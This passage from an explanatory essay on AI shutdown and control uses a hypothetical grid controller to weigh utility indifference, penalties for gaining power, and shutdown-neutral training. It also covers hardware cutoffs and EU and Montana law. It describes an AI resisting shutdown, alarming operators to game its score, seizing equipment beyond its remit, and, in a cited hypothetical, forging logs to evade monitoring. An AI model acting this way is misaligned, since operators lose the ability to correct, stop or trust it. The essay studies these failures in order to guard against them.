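U_off + E[U_on | not pressed] − E[U_off | pressed]

where U_off is the total score with a shutdown, U_on is the total without one, and E means the expected value. On average the two U_off terms cancel, so the controller expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button.

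In the invented city, with continued scoring and γ = 0.99, a permanent shutdown costs the controller $200,000, so engineers could add $200,000 to its score when they switch it off. But a fixed payment becomes wrong when the fallback's performance changes. If the fallback deteriorates until it costs $3,000 an hour more than the controller, the loss rises to $300,000 and the controller has a $100,000 incentive to resist. If the fallback improves until the gap is only $1,000 an hour, the controller gains $100,000 from a shutdown and has an incentive to provoke one. The payment therefore has to change with the controller's own expectations, as the formula requires.

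Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that would also repair its safety measures and preserve people's ability to correct it as it changed. Even a perfectly calculated payment, which makes the controller indifferent to shutdown, gives it no reason to do either. If testing the shutdown button costs $50 a month, the controller can save that money by skipping the tests, even if the button then fails. If it writes a new program to manage the batteries, it has no incentive to make that program obey the button.

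The formula can also reward a controller for managing the news, in this case by getting operators to press the button when costs are high. Suppose tomorrow's cost is equally likely to be $600,000 or $900,000, depending on the gas price, for an average of $750,000. If the controller can alarm the operators into pressing the button whenever the price is high, the button will go unpressed only when the price is low. The expected cost without a press then falls to $600,000, and the formula also assigns the controller that cost when the operators do press. Its score improves by $150,000 without saving any money.

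Utility indifference doesn't reduce the value of more equipment to the controller, and can increase it. Because the payment cancels the effect of a shutdown, the controller plans as though nobody will ever press the button. Control of the neighbour's switch saves $3,000 an hour, starting in the next hour, for as long as the controller runs. That control is worth about $148,000 if there is a 1% chance of shutdown each hour, and $297,000 to a controller that ignores that chance. Soares and colleagues examined several proposals and concluded that none met all the requirements they had set.

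### Penalties for gaining power

Engineers can instead charge the controller for changing what it is able to do. Turner proposed such a method, attainable utility preservation, before he proved the power-seeking theorems. The agent gets its usual reward, minus a penalty for changing how well it could pursue a set of unrelated goals:

R(s, a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Here R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s. Qᵢ is the total reward the agent could expect on extra goal i after taking that action, or after doing nothing. The number λ sets the size of the penalty for each change in Qᵢ.

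Suppose the extra goals are low emissions, full batteries and low losses, each measured in dollars, and that control of the neighbour's switch would raise the totals the controller could achieve by $100,000, $200,000 and $300,000, an average of $200,000. The switch is worth $297,000, so the controller still gains $97,000 by taking it if λ = 1, but would lose $103,000 if λ = 2 and therefore leaves it alone.

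The penalty can also discourage the controller from blocking a shutdown. If an operator is about to switch it off, doing nothing would leave it unable to pursue any of the extra goals. Blocking the shutdown would preserve all those abilities, so it counts as a large change compared with doing nothing. But if engineers instead compared the controller's abilities with those it had before the operator reached for the switch, the shutdown itself would count as the large change, and the penalty would give the controller another reason to prevent it.

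In Turner's experiments, the method produced cautious agents that kept their options open, even when he generated the extra goals at random. It worked in small grid games and in more complex ones based on Conway's Game of Life, where the agents lost no performance on their main task. However, he says he has no method that reliably stops AI agents from seeking power.

On a real grid, the penalty would also apply to useful changes. Removing the hydro line's limit saves the city $6,000 an hour, but it would be penalised because it changes what the controller can achieve on other goals. The formula ignores the direction of a change, so the controller would be penalised even for handing equipment back. Engineers could penalise only gains, but they would still have to choose λ and the extra goals. If the estimates came from a simulator that didn't include managers, gaining influence over managers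 would not increase the penalty.

### No preference about how long it runs

Thornley's theorem shows that an agent with a preference about its shutdown button will try to influence the button, so he proposes training agents without that preference. Such an agent can prefer one history to another only if both are the same length, where a history is everything the agent does and that happens to it until shutdown. For example, it prefers a cheap week to an expensive week, but has no preference between any week and any month.

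If the controller valued a certain week and a certain month equally, an extra dollar saved in the month would make it prefer the month. Under Thornley's proposal, the controller has no preference between them, and the extra dollar doesn't create one, so engineers don't have to calculate a payment that balances a short run against a long one.

Thornley adds a rule for choosing between actions that affect the length of the run. The agent rejects an option if another is at least as good for every possible length and better for at least one. Suppose operators plan to switch the controller off after a day, and it could spend $500 on a scheme that would probably keep it running for 30 days. An ordinary controller would buy the scheme, because 29 more days of savings are worth about $1.4 million. Thornley's controller only compares runs of the same length. The scheme makes both a one-day run and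 a 30-day run $500 more expensive, so the controller rejects it.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way. The agents collect coins on a small board and can press a button that makes the game last longer. The more often an agent has recently chosen a game length, the less reward it gets for choosing that length again, so its best strategy is to vary the length while collecting as many coins as it can in each game.

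Thorstad sets out the two measures that Cullen and colleagues used. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(length l) × log₂ Pr(length l)

With two possible game lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1. One that chooses the longer game 90% of the time scores 0.47, and one that always does so scores 0. Usefulness is the fraction of the maximum possible coins that the agent collects at each length, averaged according to how often it chooses that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

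Thorstad objects that this definition of usefulness misses a loss of performance. Suppose the short game has 1 coin within reach and the long game has 10. An ordinary agent extends the game and collects 10, while a neutral agent averages 5.5. Both get the maximum usefulness score, because the measure does not compare the long game with the short one. If the long game held 1,000 coins, the neutral agent would still choose the short one half the time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness.

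Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they should not pay their taxes because they will be richer if they don't, whether or not they go to jail. This person mistakenly ignores how not paying affects their chance of going to jail. Neutral agents similarly ignore how their choices affect the length of their run, though a longer run is often valuable because the agent can do more good in it.

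For the invented city, this loss needn't be large. Suppose the controller's cooling fan is failing and the controller will stop tonight unless it orders a replacement, which is free under a service contract. A neutral controller might order the fan only half the time. If it stops, the city pays an extra $2,000 an hour until someone fixes it. A day's outage would therefore cost $48,000, and the half chance of one makes the expected cost $24,000. But the company can have a technician or a simple maintenance program order fans instead. The loss in performance is much greater for a system that has to keep itself running without people nearby, such as a space probe.

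A controller that is neutral about how long it runs would still have a reason to acquire equipment. Free use of the neighbour's switch makes a run of any length cheaper, whether a day or a month, so the controller prefers to have it. If the switch cost $100,000, it would pay for itself after about 33 hours. Buying it would make shorter runs more expensive and longer ones cheaper, so Thornley's rule alone wouldn't settle the choice.

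The proposal also has gaps in how it handles shutdown. A neutral controller would still cancel the manual crew's shift, because that saves $300 an hour however long the run lasts. The proposal doesn't cover an operator who takes over for an afternoon and then hands back control. If the run ends on the same day with or without the interruption, both histories have the same length, so the controller can prefer the uninterrupted one.

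### Limits on what the controller can do

All these proposals depend on training that produces the intended objective, and engineers can't easily confirm that it has. Engineers can also restrict the controller's abilities, which works even if the objective is wrong.

A **fixed action set** lists everything the controller can do, such as setting generator output and charging batteries. If the list doesn't include opening the neighbour's switch or changing staff schedules, the controller's incentive to do so is harmless. The drawback is that people have to arrange any expansion themselves. If the company's lawyers take three months to agree a contract for the switch, the city misses about $6.5 million in savings. A fixed set also makes the controller less useful in an unforeseen emergency. The limit is weak if the listed actions include sending messages to staff.

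**Short planning periods** weaken the incentive by making future benefits count for little. With γ = 0.5 per hour, removing the shutdown path was worth only $40 in the invented city. But a controller with that discount factor would make poor use of the batteries. Suppose it can buy 100 megawatt-hours at noon for $2,000 and deliver 90 of them six hours later, replacing gas power worth $4,500. At γ = 0.5, that later saving counts for only $70, so the controller doesn't charge the batteries. At γ = 0.9, the saving counts for about $2,390 and charging is worthwhile, but the value of removing the shutdown path rises to about $1,650, which is still far below the $99,500 at γ = 0.99.

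Engineers can avoid some of this loss by giving the controller a separate task each day and setting a price for the energy left in the batteries or behind the dam at midnight. The controller then has a reason to save water for winter without having to plan that far ahead. But a short period does little to limit expansion that saves money immediately, such as expansion to the neighbour's switch, which saves $3,000 in the first hour.

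**Protection hardware outside the controller's reach** can enforce a limit whatever the software does. Engineers can put the settings of protective relays behind a physical key instead of on the network. However, fixed limits have to be cautious. If a line can safely carry 650 megawatts in cold weather but the relay always trips above 600, the city replaces 50 megawatts of hydro power with gas and pays an extra $1,500 an hour on cold days. The controller still has an incentive to get the setting changed, so operators should be careful about its advice on the setting.

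A **rehearsed fallback** guards against the gradual neglect that makes shutdown unaffordable. In the invented city, keeping the old software and staff who regularly practise using it costs $400 an hour, or about $3.5 million a year, but holds the cost of a shutdown at $13,000 an hour instead of $5 million. Restoring the full gas reserve costs another $600 an hour and lowers the shutdown cost to $3,000.

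If scoring continues after shutdown, a better fallback also weakens the controller's own incentive to prevent shutdown. If engineers cut the cost gap between the fallback and the controller from $2,000 to $1,000 an hour, the value of removing the shutdown path falls from $99,500 to about $49,750.

| Remedy | Reason to resist shutdown | Reason to widen control | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain objective | Weaker while real doubt remains | Weaker for steps people might oppose | Waiting for operators |
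| Utility indifference | Removed if the payment is right | Remains, and may grow | The button and its upkeep have no value to the controller |
| Penalty for changed abilities | Removed if λ and the comparison are right | Removed if λ is high enough | Discourages useful changes |
| No preference about length | Removed if resistance costs anything | Remains | Doesn't protect useful running time |
| Fixed action set | Remains, with fewer means | Remains, with fewer means | Slow expansion, less help in emergencies |
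| Short planning period | Much weaker | Weaker only for slow gains | Misses slow savings |
| Separate protection hardware | Remains | Remains | Cautious limits |
| Rehearsed fallback | Weaker with continued scoring | Remains | $400 an hour or more |

A company could reasonably combine several of these measures. A daily planning period, a fixed action set and a rehearsed fallback need no new theory, and their failures are easier to notice than a mistake in a formula.

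### Cutting the controller's own power

As a last resort, people could try to cut off the computer's electricity. Hiroshi Okamoto, chief technology officer of TEPCO Power Grid, which runs the network around Tokyo, calls the authority to do this "Feeder Sovereignty". In *Sovereignty by Design*, a 2026 article for CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, he argues that software can't reliably restrain other software. He therefore wants people to have the authority to limit or suspend an AI's electricity, through controls physically separate from anything the AI manages. A tamper-resistant hardware module would store the rules where no AI process could rewrite them.

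The cut would apply only to the computing equipment. Cooling, fire protection and other safety systems would stay on separate circuits, much as an emergency reactor shutdown stops the nuclear reaction while pumps continue to remove heat. Okamoto also wants AI systems to run at full capacity when renewable power is plentiful and idle when it is scarce.

His article treats AI as a consumer of electricity, but a grid controller would also be a supplier. Unless engineers exclude the line to its own data centre from its control, the controller could direct the supply that people hoped to cut. For grid operations, Okamoto suggests a different safeguard, in which a neural network forecasts demand and a separate set of readable rules checks that the resulting plan respects the grid's limits, so that operators can inspect the reasoning. These rules would catch an overloaded line, but they would catch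 unauthorised use of the neighbour's switch only if they recorded who owned the switch.

Okamoto writes that "physical authority guarantees control", but in the United States that authority doesn't yet exist in a usable form. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University report, concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system quickly. If private companies refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts.

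Colgan and colleagues describe a ladder of six responses:

1. detect the problem;
2. disconnect the AI from networks and revoke its passwords;
3. have the developer shut down the model;
4. have the data centre's operator shut down the building;
5. compel internet companies to disconnect it;
6. cut off electricity from the grid.

They rank cutting grid power last because it is the least precise response and the most damaging. It may not work, since data centres have backup generators and batteries, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Officials would also have to find the AI, which could be at any of many small sites because running a model takes much less computing power than training one. If it could copy itself elsewhere faster than officials could issue an order, cutting the power would probably achieve nothing.

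A capable system could cause the responses to fail together. In a hypothetical example from Colgan and colleagues, a company adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations. The model gives itself new passwords and sends the company false logs, so the company's own monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer has no control over the adapted version and can't switch it off.

The invented city is in a better position. Its company knows where the controller is, owns or rents the equipment, presumably wants to be able to stop it, and doesn't need a court order to disconnect it. Cutting the feeder might leave the controller running, because control rooms have backup power for blackouts, when operators need them most. Disconnecting the links that carry its commands to the power stations would be quicker. The city would then still need something to run the grid. Okamoto's hardware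 could make the disconnection more dependable, but it wouldn't keep the operators in practice at running the grid themselves.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has a rule on shutdown that doesn't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, override its output, and bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

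This rule applies to a grid controller only if the controller counts as high-risk. The European Commission includes in that category AI used as a safety component in running the electricity supply. In July 2026 the EU narrowed the definition of a safety component. The amended law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems used only for matters unrelated to safety, such as optimising performance or making a service efficient. Even an efficiency-only controller would very probably still qualify if it could black out a city, however its developer described it, because the next paragraph of the law includes any AI system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

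It is still somewhat uncertain whether a grid controller counts as a safety component. An explanatory paragraph in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) says that the developer's stated purpose determines whether a system has a safety function. The original Act's *Recital 55* describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but aren't necessary for it to function, which fits a fire alarm much better than the program that runs the grid. These paragraphs guide courts but don't override the articles, and the article on dangerous failures doesn't depend on the stated purpose. Even so, *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the Commission's draft guidelines as a "narrow gateway", so companies may well argue that their controllers fall outside it.

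The July amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure to 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but developers and users of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private grid company could therefore install a controller in November 2027 and never come under the stop-button rule, provided it didn't significantly change the design. The duties were delayed partly because technical standards were lacking. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published.

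Even when it applies, Article 14 doesn't explicitly require a rehearsed fallback. A grid can't simply halt, so a company would need another way to run it to reach a safe state. A regulator could read the rule as requiring regular drills, but a company might argue that a manual mode nobody had used for years was enough. The article also doesn't limit how much equipment a controller may acquire.

An early version of a 2025 Montana bill, preserved in the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. It would also have required them to maintain and test a fallback, with a review every year. Legislators removed these duties before passing the bill. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* confirms the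 removal of the shutdown requirement.

Montana's law, codified in the Montana Code Annotated as *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only that the company write a reasonable risk management policy after putting the AI into service. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, and a plan prepared under federal rules is enough. A careful company might include a shutdown path and regular drills, but the section does not require either.

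One section of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) applies to AI that makes, or substantially influences, a "consequential decision", but the act never defines that phrase, so it isn't clear which controllers the section covers. The act also allows the state to restrict the lawful use of computers only where it can show a compelling public interest. An early version listed the ability to shut down AI in critical infrastructure as such an interest, but the final version instead lists the existence of a risk management policy. If Montana later tried to require a working off switch, it could still argue that the public needed one, but it could no longer cite the act's list in support.
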